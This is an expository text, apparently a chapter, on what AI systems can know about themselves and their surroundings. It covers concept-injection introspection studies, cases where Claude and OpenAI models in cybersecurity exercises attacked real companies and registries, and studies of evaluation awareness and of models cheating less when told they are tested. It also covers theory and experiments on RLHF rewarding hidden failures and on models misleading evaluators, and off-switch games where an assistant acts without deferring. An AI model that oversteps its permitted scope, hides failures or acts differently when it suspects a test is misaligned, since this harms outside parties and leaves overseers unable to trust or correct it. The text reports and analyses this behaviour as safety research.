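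The model usually failed to report a weak injection, and a very strong one could make it lose track of the question or produce garbled text. After an injection of "ocean", the model once denied any injected thought but then remarked that the ocean was calm. Even in successful answers, the model may have invented extra details, such as how the thought "felt", because the experiment tested only whether it detected the injection and identified the concept.

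Lindsey also tested whether the vectors made the model more likely to say yes in general, and found that they did not increase yes answers to unrelated questions it normally answered with no. When the model was allowed to discuss any concept after reporting no injection, it still detected injections on 18 percent of 50 trials, so a tendency to mention the injected word was not needed to explain the result. Detection was rarer without the explanation in the prompt. When Lindsey asked only whether the model was experiencing anything unusual, 2 of 50 answers suggested that it had noticed the injected concept.

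Another experiment shows more clearly that a model's answer can depend on information absent from the text. Lindsey forced Opus 4.1 to give an out-of-place reply, "bread", and then asked whether it had meant to say that. The model usually answered that the word was an accident. It more often accepted the word as intentional if Lindsey had injected the concept of bread into its activations before the forced reply, even though the text of the conversation was the same. Injecting the concept after the reply had no similar effect.

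The result also shows that such reports can be false. The model had not chosen the word in either case, but the injection made it accept responsibility and sometimes invent a reason. Apparently, its answer depended on an internal trace that normally accompanies an intention, and the injection created that trace without the intention.

### Replications and mechanisms

Researchers have since found similar effects in models whose weights anyone can download. *Latent Introspection* (2026) injected a concept into Qwen-32B while it processed the first turn of a conversation, then stopped the injection before the model answered a question about it. The paper also examined the scores the model gave to possible next words, which can contain a signal too weak to change the written answer. Both Qwen-32B and a 70-billion-parameter Llama model showed signs of detecting the injection.

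Prompting had a much less consistent effect. A document about introspection helped Qwen-32B, but a similar document lowered Llama's accuracy from 75.2 to 37.9 percent. A low score may therefore reflect the prompt as much as what the model can detect.

*Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) traced the effect through the training and internals of open-weight models. Before the later stages of training, Gemma3-27B reported an injection about 40 percent of the time whether or not there was one. In OLMo-3.1-32B, training on example answers did not produce a useful detector either. The model began to distinguish trials with an injection from those without one after *direct preference optimization*, which trains it to favour the better of two answers to the same prompt. At one setting, its detection rate then exceeded its near-zero false-positive rate by 9.8 percentage points.

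The experimenters found a mechanism in Gemma that fits this change. Some features, which they call "gates", promote a default answer of no. Other features in earlier layers respond to unusual activations and suppress the gates, which allows the model to answer yes. Different concepts activate different early features, but these suppress a common set of gates. Largely separate mechanisms in later layers identify the concept.

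The experimenters built pairs of exactly opposite vectors from easily detected concepts, and in 23.3 percent of the pairs both vectors triggered detection. That could not happen if the vectors only pushed the model along a single direction from no to yes, so the result is stronger evidence of an internal detector than the answers alone. One direction still accounted for part of the effect, so a general tendency toward certain answers may contribute to it.

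Training can also suppress reports that a model is able to make. The experimenters removed an activation direction associated with refusing requests from Gemma and tested it at a lower injection strength. Its detection rate rose from 10.8 to 63.8 percent, while false positives rose from zero to 7.3 percent. The rate of both detecting and correctly naming the concept rose less, from 4.6 to 24.1 percent, so the altered model was much better at detecting a change than at identifying the concept. In a separate test, adding a small trained adjustment to the model raised detection of new concepts by 75 percentage points without increasing false positives.

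Whether this amounts to introspection is disputed. In the LessWrong discussion *Emergent introspective awareness in large language models*, one commenter objects that the research confuses introspective awareness with detecting an external signal. The injected vector comes from outside, but by the time the detector responds, it is part of the model's internal state, and the text doesn't reveal it. The stronger objection is that a mechanism that detects outside disturbances may not detect the model's ordinary intentions or mistakes. Lindsey acknowledges that it is unclear how the results carry over to natural conditions. *Latent Introspection* cites a stricter standard, which requires both privileged access and second-order computation (computation about the model's own states), and leaves open whether its evidence meets that standard.

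Opus 4.1's reports of an injection were much more informative than its denials. If half of all trials contain an injection and the model reports one-fifth of those injections with no false positives, a denial lowers the probability of an injection only from 50 to about 44 percent. The altered version of Gemma missed fewer injections but raised more false alarms. At its error rates, just 8 percent of its reported detections would be correct if only 1 trial in 100 contained an injection.

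## What an AI agent can know of the world it acts in

An AI agent can be as wrong about its surroundings as about its own activations, because it learns about its surroundings only through text, images and tool results. Suppose an agent has to delete old records from a customer database, which may be the company's live database or a copy an engineer made for practice. If both return the same tables and messages, the agent can't tell which one it is about to delete from.

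### When two environments give the same inputs

To make the argument exact, let h be the agent's history, meaning every input it has received and every action it has taken. Its policy π gives the probability π(a | h) of each next action a. An environment E gives the probability E(o | h, a) that input o comes back. The probability of a whole record of actions a₁, a₂, … and inputs o₁, o₂, … is then

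π(a₁ | h₀) · E(o₁ | h₀, a₁) · π(a₂ | h₁) · E(o₂ | h₁, a₂) · …

where h₀ is the starting prompt and each later history adds the latest action and input. Suppose that a real environment and a simulated one have the same values of E for every history the agent can reach. Every factor is then the same in both, so every record has the same probability in both. If the agent empties the practice copy in 30 percent of runs, it will also empty the live database in 30 percent of runs.

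The same is true of a more capable model, because π can be any rule. A check doesn't help if it returns the same result in both environments. An agent that must be safe in the real environment therefore has to behave in the simulated one in a way that would be acceptable if the simulation were real. The two environments need to match only up to the harmful action, because later evidence can't prevent it.

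Real and simulated environments seldom match exactly, but a close match still limits how differently an agent can behave in them. Suppose the best possible judge, shown a record that is equally likely to come from either environment, could name the right one 60 percent of the time. The probability of any action can then differ between the two by at most 20 percentage points. If the agent attacked a target in 50 percent of simulated runs and only 20 percent of real ones, a judge who guessed "simulated" whenever it attacked and "real" otherwise would be right 65 percent of the time, which contradicts the assumption that no judge can exceed 60 percent.

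A test that closely resembles real use is helpful for predicting how an agent will behave there, because it gives a fair sample of the agent's behavior. The resemblance is dangerous when the test asks the agent to do something that would be harmful outside the test.

### Security exercises that reached real companies

Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (30 July 2026) describes how Claude models broke into the systems of three real organisations during tests. Anthropic had reviewed 141,006 test runs after OpenAI disclosed that its own models had escaped from a test environment. Six of the runs led to the breaches.

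The models were doing capture-the-flag exercises, which required them to break into a made-up company's network and find a hidden piece of text. The prompt described the environment as a simulation with no internet access, and it set no limits on where to look. But because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, the firm that supplied the exercises, the machines could reach the internet. Like the valve light at Three Mile Island, the prompt reflected the intended state of the equipment rather than its actual state.

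A realistic-looking target was weak evidence against what the prompt said, since these exercises commonly include realistic details. The three models each came across better evidence later and responded to it differently.

In an exercise, Claude Opus 4.7 was looking for a made-up company with the same name as a real website. It had trouble reaching the simulated target, found the real company online and took it for the intended one. In all four runs, it eventually acknowledged in its reasoning text that the system was real, though in two it reasoned that the real company must be part of the exercise. It didn't stop in any run, and it gained access to a database holding several hundred rows of the company's data.

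Claude Mythos 5 planned to publish a malicious software package in a public registry, expecting a made-up company's computers to install it. Early in the run, it reasoned that doing this on the real internet would be a real attack and unacceptable. It then decided that the registry was simulated, because it didn't recognise the authorities that certified its connections and because the computers showed the year as 2026. Both the authorities and the date were genuine. A model's training data ends some time before anyone uses the model, which may be why the correct date looked staged. When strangers' computers began installing the package, the model took them for scripted parts of the exercise, but the package ran on 15 real systems.

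The third model, an internal research version, couldn't reach its target either, so it searched online and broke into one company's application. Later it noticed that the machine was in a cloud account with no connection to the exercise. It concluded that the target was real and stopped.

No observation could have counted against Mythos 5's explanation, because a good enough simulation would produce the same certificates, dates and visitors. An agent in that position doesn't have to settle whether the registry is real. Even if it is 95 percent sure that the registry is fake, publishing the package carries a 1 in 20 chance of attacking strangers. Mythos 5 could safely stop and ask in either case, whereas the drone in the earlier example had no action that was safe in both of its possible situations.

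Anthropic considers the incidents closer to an operational failure than a failure of alignment, meaning how well the models' behaviour matches what the developer intends. That is plausible for Mythos 5, although Anthropic also thinks the model went too far, whatever it believed. It is less convincing for Opus 4.7. Anthropic writes that when a model recognised a real system and continued, it assumed this was part of the challenge, but Anthropic describes such reasoning in only two of the four runs. Only the newest model stopped, but Anthropic cautions against inferring a trend from three uncontrolled incidents.

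The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, had a similar incident in the same month, but it had deliberately given its agents internet access. OpenAI, whose GPT-5.6 Sol accounted for two of the 19 events, says AISI did this so that agents could download tools. The prompt identified the simulated networks as targets and named several systems as out of bounds. Agents still took unsanctioned action on the live internet, some of it directed at real people. According to the AISI technical paper, quoted by the programmer Simon Willison, it is uncertain how far the model recognised that these people were real.

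### How often models suspect a test

The opposite mistake, taking a test for real use, has become less likely as models have improved. *Evaluation awareness* is a model's recognition, stated or not, that it is probably being tested. The Decoder's *AI models can spot when they're being tested and act differently* describes a study by Needham and colleagues, who gave nine models 1,000 transcripts from tests and real use to classify. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 0.95 on transcripts of agents at work. All the models guessed "test" too often. Agents can also learn more from an environment than its designers intend. In April 2026 AISI reported that an agent in one of its sealed environments had worked out the institute's name, despite countermeasures.

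In *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, OpenAI researchers Hsu and Arnesen (2026) compared how six models behaved in a safety test and in comparable real situations. In the test, an agent at work meets a barrier, such as a message denying it access, and succeeds if it respects the barrier. The real situations came from anonymised records of Codex, OpenAI's programming tool. All six models succeeded less often in the test, the reverse of the natural worry that models behave better when tested.

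Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026) reports that, depending on the model, the reasoning text mentioned a test in 57.0 to 83.7 percent of test attempts, against 4.6 to 23.5 percent in real use. Success rates were 10.2 to 37.4 percentage points lower in the test. A model succeeded 61.3 percent of the time when it correctly guessed that the test was about respecting warnings, but only 22.8 percent of the time when it guessed that the test was about resisting malicious instructions planted in its material, perhaps because it took the warning itself for a trick.

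Those last two figures show only a correlation, but Hsu and Arnesen also tested the effect of changing what the agents were told. Telling them that they were in an evaluation made no significant difference. Telling them the correct objective raised their success substantially, and telling them a wrong one lowered it. How a model interprets a test's objective therefore seems to matter more than whether it recognizes the test. However, the test cases matched real ones only approximately, and the study covered only six models from one developer.

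*Not All Eval-Awareness is Equal* found a similar split in the open-weight model Qwen3-32B. The model's compliance rate was 24 to 46 percentage points higher when its reasoning treated a request as a test of its ability to follow instructions than when it treated the request as a test of its boundaries.

Other models may respond to the mere fact of being tested. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) reports a quick experiment on one artificial task, in which a line added to the prompt said that the environment was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. The author chose the wording that had seemed most telling in earlier work. With the line added, cheating by Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 fell from 34 to 7 percent of runs, while its predecessor's fell only from 57 to 53 percent. The author calls the result very tentative.

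A test that misjudges how often a model misbehaves can still help compare models. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* reports that models with better scores on the warnings test tended to do better in real use. It adds that a test may not stay realistic, because newer models notice inconsistencies that older ones missed.

### What stated suspicion measures

All these percentages are based on what a model wrote. A written suspicion doesn't show that the model is conscious or intends to hide anything (Exame, 2026). It also doesn't show that the suspicion affected what the model did. The wording can be ambiguous too. In reasoning published by OpenAI, a model worked out in detail how its answer might be scored, but referred to both an evaluation and a training environment.

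If a model doesn't mention that it is being tested, that is only weak evidence that it hasn't noticed. *Toward Dealing with Unverbalized Eval Awareness* points out that if models recognise a test and act on that without saying so, monitoring their output will miss the recognition. According to Sweta Kumari's article *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable*, Anthropic also accepts in its 2026 risk report that models may recognise tests more consistently than researchers believe.

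A model that suspects it is being tested during real use is mistaken, and it could do harm if it then treats a real system as fake. Real sessions greatly outnumber tests, so even a low error rate produces many false suspicions. If a model voiced suspicion in 70 percent of tests and 10 percent of real sessions, 10 tests and 1,000 real sessions would produce 7 correct suspicions and 100 wrong ones.

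OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) examined whether a new model behaved better because it suspected it was being evaluated. OpenAI replayed 54,218 coding tasks from its own staff, with a language model simulating the tools' output. GPT-6 Astra's reasoning showed this suspicion in 9.6 percent of the tasks and GPT-5.6 Sol's in 2.8 percent, compared with 0.76 percent in the original sessions, which came from several models. Astra received 53 percent fewer flags for serious misbehaviour than Sol. When OpenAI excluded every task in which either model had stated suspicion, Astra received about 57 percent fewer, so stated suspicion doesn't account for the improvement, though unstated suspicion might.

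OpenAI also asked GPT-5.6 Sol to pick the real session from pairs of an original and a replay. It picked Astra's replay 42.6 percent of the time, where 50 percent would mean it couldn't tell them apart. A better judge might identify the original more often, so this result doesn't put an upper limit on what Astra could detect.

Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, found much higher rates in its own scenarios. Astra voiced awareness in 41.1 percent of samples at a high reasoning setting and 50.6 percent at the highest. Partly for this reason, Apollo concluded that the low rates of misbehaviour it saw were not substantial evidence for or against Astra's alignment.

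### Ignorance and disregard

An agent that oversteps a limit may not know that its target is real, may not know that the limit applies, or may know both and go ahead anyway. Better information can correct the first two cases but not the third.

AISI's tests of Astra help to separate these cases. AISI placed the model in simulations of difficult security exercises in which earlier attempts had failed and internet access seemed to have been left on by accident. Other language models produced all the tool results, so Astra couldn't reach any real system. AISI counted how often Astra attacked software projects outside the exercise. According to OpenAI, it did so in 60 of 499 runs when the instructions didn't mention whether the internet was in bounds, and in 2 of 500 when they more explicitly ruled it out.

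Financial Express reports different counts from AISI's tests, with completed attacks falling from 26 of 50 runs to 4 of 49 once the instructions made everything not listed off limits. The two sets of figures shouldn't be combined, but both show a large drop.

Astra's behaviour best fits a model that treats anything not clearly forbidden as allowed, which is also how OpenAI explains much of the misbehaviour it sees in coding work. If Astra had simply disregarded limits, clearer wording would have changed little. In a subset of runs more likely to lead it out of bounds, its reasoning considered the scope of the exercise every time, yet it still often went beyond what the testers intended.

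Some of the behaviour looks more like disregard, because Astra apparently knew that it needed an answer from the user and didn't have one. It often tried to ask for permission, but it sometimes went ahead after receiving only automated messages, including some that its reasoning had identified as automated.

Two things complicate this reading. An explicit limit gives the model a hint about what is being tested, and Hsu and Arnesen's results suggest that such a hint can improve behaviour by itself. Astra's reasoning also often mentioned that the environment might be simulated, sometimes citing real flaws in the simulation. If it attacked only when it had correctly recognised a simulation, the tests would be much weaker evidence about its behaviour in real use. AISI began further experiments on this, noting that other models had wrongly described parts of a real environment as simulated before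 acting outside their permitted limits.

To tell whether an agent is knowingly disregarding a limit, an experimenter would need runs in which the limit is explicit and the agent believes its targets are real. The agent's reasoning text can help identify such runs, but it may omit things the agent has noticed. A developer can reduce the danger without knowing why an agent crosses a limit, by listing the permitted systems in the prompt and blocking network access to all others. Anthropic thinks a clear statement of scope would probably have kept Claude off the internet. The block would also stop an agent that misread the list or decided to ignore it, provided someone had checked that the block worked.

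## Judging an AI from partial or altered measurements

Developers train language models partly on people's judgements of the models' work. Like the crew at Three Mile Island, these judges see a partial record of what happened and have to infer the rest. They then score the work, and training makes the model more likely to repeat whatever scored well. If a record misleads the judges into giving a high score, training can therefore teach the model to produce more records like it.

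### Reinforcement learning from human feedback

*Reinforcement learning* adjusts a policy by trial and error so that it earns more reward. For many tasks, nobody can write the reward as a formula. *Reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF) estimates it from people's choices:

1. The model does the same task twice, and a person picks the better result.
2. Developers train a second model, the *reward model*, to predict such choices.
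3. They adjust the first model's weights so that its work scores higher with the reward model.

Suppose an evaluator values two results at V₁ and V₂. Theorists often assume that she picks the first with probability

1 / (1 + exp(−β(V₁ − V₂)))

where β measures how consistently she picks the result she values more. If β is 1, a result worth two points more wins 88 percent of the time. The probability depends only on the difference between the values, so with enough comparisons a learner can work out every difference. It then knows all the values except for a constant added to each, which doesn't affect which policy is best.

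This guarantee depends on the evaluator seeing everything she cares about. But an agent may do much of its work on websites and servers she never looks at, and she may not have time to read a long record in full.

### When the evaluator sees only part of the work

Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *When Your AIs Deceive You*, analysed what RLHF learns from an evaluator with a partial view. Let s be the full sequence of states in one attempt at a task and G(s) its true value to her. She sees only a record o, and her belief b(s | o) gives each sequence a probability. She compares records by their expected values:

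V(o) = Σₛ b(s | o) · G(s)

Standard RLHF treats the human evaluator's choices as if she had seen everything, so it gives each sequence of events the value she assigns to its record. A policy therefore does well under RLHF if its records look good to her.

The numbers in this example are invented. An agent installs a program, and its log records only errors. A success is worth 10 and a failure that appears in the log is worth −3. A hidden failure is worth −5 because the user discovers it later. The agent can suppress error messages, so an empty log may mean either a success or a hidden failure. If the evaluator assigns a probability of 0.8 to success when the log is empty, she scores it at 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 5 = 7. Hiding a failure then raises the agent's score from −3 to 7, although it lowers the true value from −3 to −5.

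If an evaluator gives success a probability of q when the log is silent, she scores the log 10q − 5(1 − q) = 15q − 5. This is higher than the −3 she gives a reported failure whenever q exceeds 2/15, or about 13 percent. Even an evaluator who is 85 percent sure that silence conceals a failure would therefore still reward hiding. If she were suspicious enough to stop rewarding hiding, she would also score a silent success below a reported failure.

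Lang and colleagues distinguish two kinds of error in such scores. The *overestimation error* of a sequence is the amount by which its score exceeds its true value, or zero if it doesn't. The *underestimation error* is the amount by which the score falls short. They then define two ways in which a policy can go wrong compared with a reference policy:

- *Deceptive inflation*: the policy has a higher average overestimation error and a higher average score.
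- *Overjustification*: the policy has a lower average underestimation error but a lower average true value.

Overjustification gives the evaluator a more accurate picture but sacrifices more than the added accuracy is worth. For example, a doctoral student might spend a whole weekly meeting going through last week's work in detail, leaving no time to discuss what to do next.

Both failures can occur in the example. Suppose half the installations succeed, and the agent can also produce a long log that proves a success, but the user loses one point by reading it.

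| Policy | True value | Score | Overestimation | Underestimation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Report failures | 3.5 | 2 | 0 | 1.5 |
| Hide failures | 2.5 | 7 | 6 | 1.5 |
| Report failures and prove successes | 3 | 3 | 0 | 0 |

The best policy reports failures, but RLHF would choose one that hides them, which is an example of deceptive inflation. If the agent could not suppress errors, RLHF would choose the policy that produces the long log, which is an example of overjustification.

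Theorem 4.5 of Lang and colleagues applies when each state always produces the same observation. It compares a policy that is optimal for the scores but not for the true value with one that is optimal for the true value but not for the scores. Relative to the second policy, the first must show deceptive inflation, overjustification or both.

The theorem holds because, for any policy, the average score minus the average true value equals the average overestimation minus the average underestimation. The first policy has the higher score and the lower true value, so this difference is larger for it. Either its overestimation is higher, which is deceptive inflation, or its underestimation is lower, which is overjustification. The theorem doesn't determine how large the loss is, and it doesn't require the policy to represent the evaluator's beliefs or intend to mislead her.

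An evaluator could avoid the problem if she knew exactly which policy had produced each record and reasoned perfectly about it. In the illustration, she would score a silent log at 10 when judging the policy that reports failures and at 2.5 when judging the one that hides them. Her average scores would then equal the true values, 3.5 and 2.5. Lang and colleagues call this case unrealistic, since an evaluator who knew what the policy did would hardly need the record.

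### What a correct model of the evaluator leaves open

A learner might do better if it allowed for what the evaluator couldn't see. But even with an exact model of her beliefs and unlimited comparisons, it can determine only the expected value of each record. In the illustration, silence has an expected value of 7, and the evaluator believes there is a 0.8 probability that it means success. Values of 10 for a success and −5 for a hidden failure fit this, but so do 5 and 15, because 0.8 × 5 + 0.2 × 15 is also 7. A learner that used the second pair would treat a hidden failure as the best possible outcome.

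Lang and colleagues use the term *ambiguity* for the set of changes to the values that leave all of the evaluator's choices the same. It resembles the unobservable subspace of a linear system, except that the evaluator's wants are what is hidden. A change belongs to the ambiguity if it leaves the expected value of every record unchanged and can be produced by changing the rewards of individual states. The second condition is needed because the value of a sequence is the sum of its states' rewards.

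The second condition sometimes removes the ambiguity altogether. In one example, an agent installs the programming language Python and may then install NumPy, a library for numerical work. If the log shows only the Python installation, the agent may have stopped there or installed NumPy silently. Other, unambiguous logs fix the rewards of enough states to determine the value of stopping. The average for the ambiguous log then determines the value of the silent installation. When no ambiguity remains, a small error in the assumed beliefs causes only a small error in the inferred values.

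Lang and colleagues tested the theory on this example and on another in which the agent installs graphics drivers and then CUDA, software for computing on graphics chips. They used a simulated evaluator and a task with a few states, not people or a language model.

| Task and evaluator | Best action | Standard RLHF | RLHF with her beliefs modelled |
|---|---|---|---|
| CUDA, 50% chance of success; she gives a hidden failure probability 0.5 | Install normally | Install, hiding errors | Install, hiding errors |
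| CUDA, 10% chance of success; she gives a hidden failure probability 0.9 | Stop after the drivers | Install normally | Stop after the drivers |
| NumPy, 50% chance of success; she gives a silent success probability 0.9 | Install normally | Skip NumPy | Install normally |
| NumPy, 50% chance of success; she gives a silent success probability 0.1 | Install normally | Install with a long log | Install normally |

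Standard RLHF learned the wrong action in all four settings. Modelling the evaluator's beliefs corrected all but the first, which stayed wrong because of ambiguity. The second was also ambiguous, and Lang and colleagues attribute its correct result to luck. They also varied the evaluator's suspicion and the penalties for hiding errors and for long logs, and the learned behaviour changed almost exactly where the theory predicted.

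These results check the mathematics more than they provide evidence about current AI. Applying the remedy to a language model would require knowing what each evaluator believes about work she hasn't seen, but people don't assign a probability to every possible sequence of events. Lang and colleagues suggest modelling people's expectations about the features they care about instead. They also mention combining a few laborious evaluations based on complete information with many easier ones.

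### Why a well-meaning assistant might hide information

An AI trained on scores has a reason to hide failures because its scores differ from what people want. *Assistance games* remove that difference by giving a person and an AI the same payoff. Only the person knows what the payoff depends on, so the AI has to learn her preferences. *Observation Interference in Partially Observable Assistance Games* (Emmons, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2024) studies the case where the person and the AI each see only part of the world.

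It does help if the AI shares the person's goal. In one example, an AI installs CUDA on a machine with logging switched off, and the installation succeeds half the time. The person then decides whether to run an experiment, which gains 1 point if CUDA works and loses 2 otherwise. Without a log, running it would lose 0.5 points on average, so she doesn't. If the AI switches logging on, she runs the experiment only after a success and gains 0.5 points on average, so the best assistant reveals its failures.

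Emmons and colleagues call an action *observation interference* if it gives the person less information than another action with the same effects on the world and the same immediate reward. They found three situations in which an AI assistant may do this even when it fully shares the person's goal.

An AI assistant may know something it can communicate only by altering what a person sees. Suppose a person asks for a list of available CUDA versions, and only the assistant knows which ones work with her other software. The assistant can remove the incompatible versions from the list, which leads her to pick one that works. If it could send her a message that she could understand without effort, it wouldn't need to alter the list.

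An AI may also alter what a person sees in order to learn her preferences. In another example, a person chooses between two computers in a cluster, and the AI will later have to choose for her between one built for graphics chips and one built for ordinary processors. If both of the computers she sees have ordinary processors, her choice doesn't reveal which kind she prefers. The AI can find out by making one look like a graphics machine. The person can prevent this by telling the AI her preferences directly.

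Finally, more information can make a person choose worse. Suppose a user has to pick one of two settings for a command. The worse setting is worth 0, and the better one is worth either 1 or 7, with equal probability. A full manual gives the exact values, while a short summary only identifies the better setting, so the user expects it to be worth 4 on average. Suppose also that she chooses by the same formula as the evaluator, with β equal to 1. With the summary, she picks the better setting 98 percent of the time and gets about 3.93 on average. With the manual, she nearly always picks the better setting when it is worth 7, but only 73 percent of the time when it is worth 1. Her average is then about 3.86, so a good assistant would show her the summary.

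Emmons and colleagues avoid calling any of this deception, because a person who knows the assistant's policy can still form accurate beliefs. If she knows that the assistant removes only incompatible versions, the shortened list gives her more useful information than the full one. They prove that the assistant and the user can both play optimally without the assistant's policy as a whole reducing the information available to someone who knows it. But users seldom know the policy, and someone who sees the shortened list can't tell a helpful assistant from one that removed the versions its developer would rather she didn't use.

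### An off switch and private information

The *off-switch game*, which Dylan Hadfield-Menell and colleagues introduced in 2017, models whether an AI would let a person switch it off. The AI can act at once, switch itself off or wait for the person to decide. If both want the same outcome, and the person knows better than the AI which outcome that is, the AI loses nothing by waiting, and its uncertainty about her preferences gives it a reason to defer.

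That result assumes that the person knows everything the AI knows. Garber, Subramani and colleagues (2024), in *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*, drop this assumption. In their example, an AI has code that will delete some files. The person knows whether her computer runs version 1.0 or 2.0 of its operating system. Only the AI knows whether the code is of the legacy or the modern type. All four combinations are equally likely, and running the code has these payoffs:

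| | Legacy code | Modern code |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | +3 | −5 |
| Version 2.0 | −1 | +5 |

Not running the code is worth 0. If the AI always waits, the expected payoff is 1. On version 1.0, the code is worth −1 on average, so she stops it. On version 2.0, it is worth 2 on average, so she allows it.

The human and the AI do better if the AI runs legacy code without asking and waits for her decision only when the code is modern. Legacy code is worth 1 on average. When the code is modern, she stops the AI on version 1.0 and gains 5 on version 2.0, for an average of 2.5. The average payoff across both kinds of code is 7/4, and Garber and colleagues show that no other pair of policies does better. So the best assistant sometimes acts without giving her the chance to switch it off, even though it shares her goals and she is perfectly rational.

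If the AI could tell her the type of code, she could make the right decision in all four cases, for a payoff of 2, and the AI could always wait. In general, the AI can always defer to a person who knows everything it knows about the state. But Garber and colleagues give cases in which the AI defers less after the person receives more information, or after the AI receives less. Adding a limited channel for messages can also reduce deference.

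Like the original, the game assumes a shared goal, so its payoffs don't account for the possibility that the AI's goal is wrong, which is the main reason people want an off switch. A designer worried about that may reasonably require the AI to wait every time, even though this lowers the payoff from 7/4 to 1. Someone who sees only that the AI acted without asking can't tell whether it did so for her benefit.

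### Tests with human evaluators

In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested whether training a model on approval makes people worse at judging its output. They compared models from before and after RLHF on two tasks. In the first, a model chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice. Thirty-five evaluators, most of whom described themselves as teachers, writers, editors or college students, had three minutes to decide which answer was right. For this task, the researchers used one reward model trained on general preferences and another trained on this kind of question. In the second task, a model wrote a program, and ten students had ten minutes to decide whether it was correct. The students could run their own tests. The researchers rewarded the model for passing the two simplest tests, because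 students in a pilot study had mostly written simple ones.

| | Rise in approval | Evaluators' error rate | Wrong answers they accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, general reward model | 9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Questions, task-specific reward model | 6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Programs | 14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | up 18.3 points |

The models' answers barely became more accurate. After the models were trained with the task-specific reward model, the evaluators did worse than chance. The trained models invented or selected evidence for wrong answers and wrote programs that were harder to read but passed the evaluators' tests. A probe, a small classifier that reads a model's activations, had almost perfectly detected deception that other researchers trained into a model on purpose, but it did no better than chance on these models.

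Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, dispute Wen and colleagues' claim that this resulted from ordinary training. They found what they consider major bugs in the original code, which cut the passages so short that the model usually couldn't have known the right answer and didn't show the reward model the passage at all. When they fixed these problems for the general reward model and also switched to a newer language model, accuracy rose along with reward. They didn't repeat the study with people or rerun the programming experiment. Wen and colleagues replied that cutting long texts is common, and that withholding the passage imitates people who have no time to check it.

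The dispute weakens the claim that standard RLHF has this effect, but it fits the theory of partial observation well. A reward model that can't see the passage can reward an argument only for how it sounds. The measurements of the evaluators still show that a model trained against such a reward model can mislead people who have the passage but little time to read it.

Later tests disagree, partly because they measure different things. In *Machine Bullshit* (2025), RLHF raised the share of answers with a perfect satisfaction rating to more than 80 percent. In a simulated marketplace, it also increased empty rhetoric, vague wording, unverified claims and paltering, which means misleading people with true statements. *Strategic Dishonesty Can Undermine AI Safety Evaluations of Frontier LLMs* (2025) compared six public models, some trained only on example answers and others also on preferences.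 Preference training did not significantly change how often they faked an answer instead of complying or refusing. However, six models are too few to rule out a moderate effect, and faking an answer differs from persuading a rater that a wrong answer is right.

Made-up citations may be a clearer test. *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (2026) points out that someone has to check the citations to tell a sourced answer from one that merely looks sourced, and preference training leaves out this laborious step.

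### When some of the sensors lie

An evaluator can allow for the parts of the work she can't see if she knows which they are. Altered measurements are harder to allow for, because she doesn't know which ones to distrust. Control theorists study this as *secure state estimation*, which means finding a system's state when an attacker may have replaced some sensors' readings with arbitrary values.

Suppose three thermometers measure the same tank and at most one gives a false reading. If they read 20, 20 and 50 °C, the tank is at 20 °C, because any other temperature would mean that at least two readings were false. If there are only two thermometers and they read 20 and 50 °C, either could be wrong, so the operator knows that one reading is false but can't tell what the temperature is.

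For a linear system without noise, an estimator can tolerate q corrupted sensors only if the state remains observable after any 2q sensors are removed. If one thermometer is corrupted, a set of three meets this condition because removing any two leaves one to measure the temperature, but a set of two does not because none would remain.

To see why the number is 2q, suppose that after some 2q sensors are removed, the rest can't distinguish two states, a and b. Suppose also that half of the removed sensors had sent the readings for a and the other half the readings for b, while the rest sent readings that fit both. The true state could be a, with false readings from the second half, or b, with false readings from the first. Either explanation requires only q sensors to be wrong, so no estimator can tell which state is the true one.

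The condition is also sufficient. Any two explanations with at most q liars each trust all but at most 2q of the sensors in common. If those shared sensors determine the state, the two explanations must agree about it. (Detecting that somebody has altered the readings, without correcting them, requires observability only after the removal of any q sensors, which is why two thermometers can reveal a liar.)

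The number of sensors alone doesn't determine whether a system can tolerate false readings. Suppose the coasting cart has two position sensors and a speedometer. One position sensor reads 3, 5 and 7, the other reads 13, 15 and 17, and the speedometer reads 2 every time. One of the position sensors is giving false readings, but the speedometer is consistent with both. Removing the two position sensors would leave only the speedometer, which can't determine the cart's position, so this set of three can't tolerate even one sensor giving false readings.

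Finding which sensors are giving false readings can also take a lot of computation. If 5 of 20 sensors are false, an estimator that tried every group of five would have to check 15,504 groups, although faster methods work for many systems.

The guarantee depends on q, the limit on how many sensors an attacker can alter. If three thermometers all send their readings through one computer, an attacker who controls that computer can make them all read 50 °C. Similarly, an evaluator of an AI agent may have a log, a summary and a set of test results, but if the agent could edit all three, they don't count as independent sensors, and their agreement is no evidence against tampering.

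### Eliciting latent knowledge

When an AI could have altered everything that people see, its internal state may still contain the missing information. *Eliciting latent knowledge*, a 2021 report from the AI safety group Alignment Research Center, asks how to train a model to report what it knows in such a case.

In ARC's thought experiment, an AI protects a diamond in a vault by operating complicated machinery. People watch through a camera. Part of the AI, the *predictor*, forecasts what the camera will show after a given series of actions. Some actions would keep the diamond safe, and others would let a thief take it but alter the camera so that the diamond still appeared to be there. To forecast the picture correctly in the second case, the predictor may need to represent the tampering, even though the camera doesn't show it.

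The developers therefore train a *reporter*, which reads the predictor's internal state and answers questions such as "Is the diamond in the vault?" They train it on situations that people can judge correctly. At least two very different reporters would do well:

- The *direct translator* finds what the predictor represents about the diamond and puts it into words.
- The *human simulator* works out what the camera will show, then gives the answer that a person watching would give.

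These two reporters always agree as long as the camera is reliable and the people judge correctly, so no number of such examples can favour one over the other. If a thief takes the diamond and puts a photograph in front of the camera, the direct translator answers that the diamond is gone, while the human simulator answers that it is still there.

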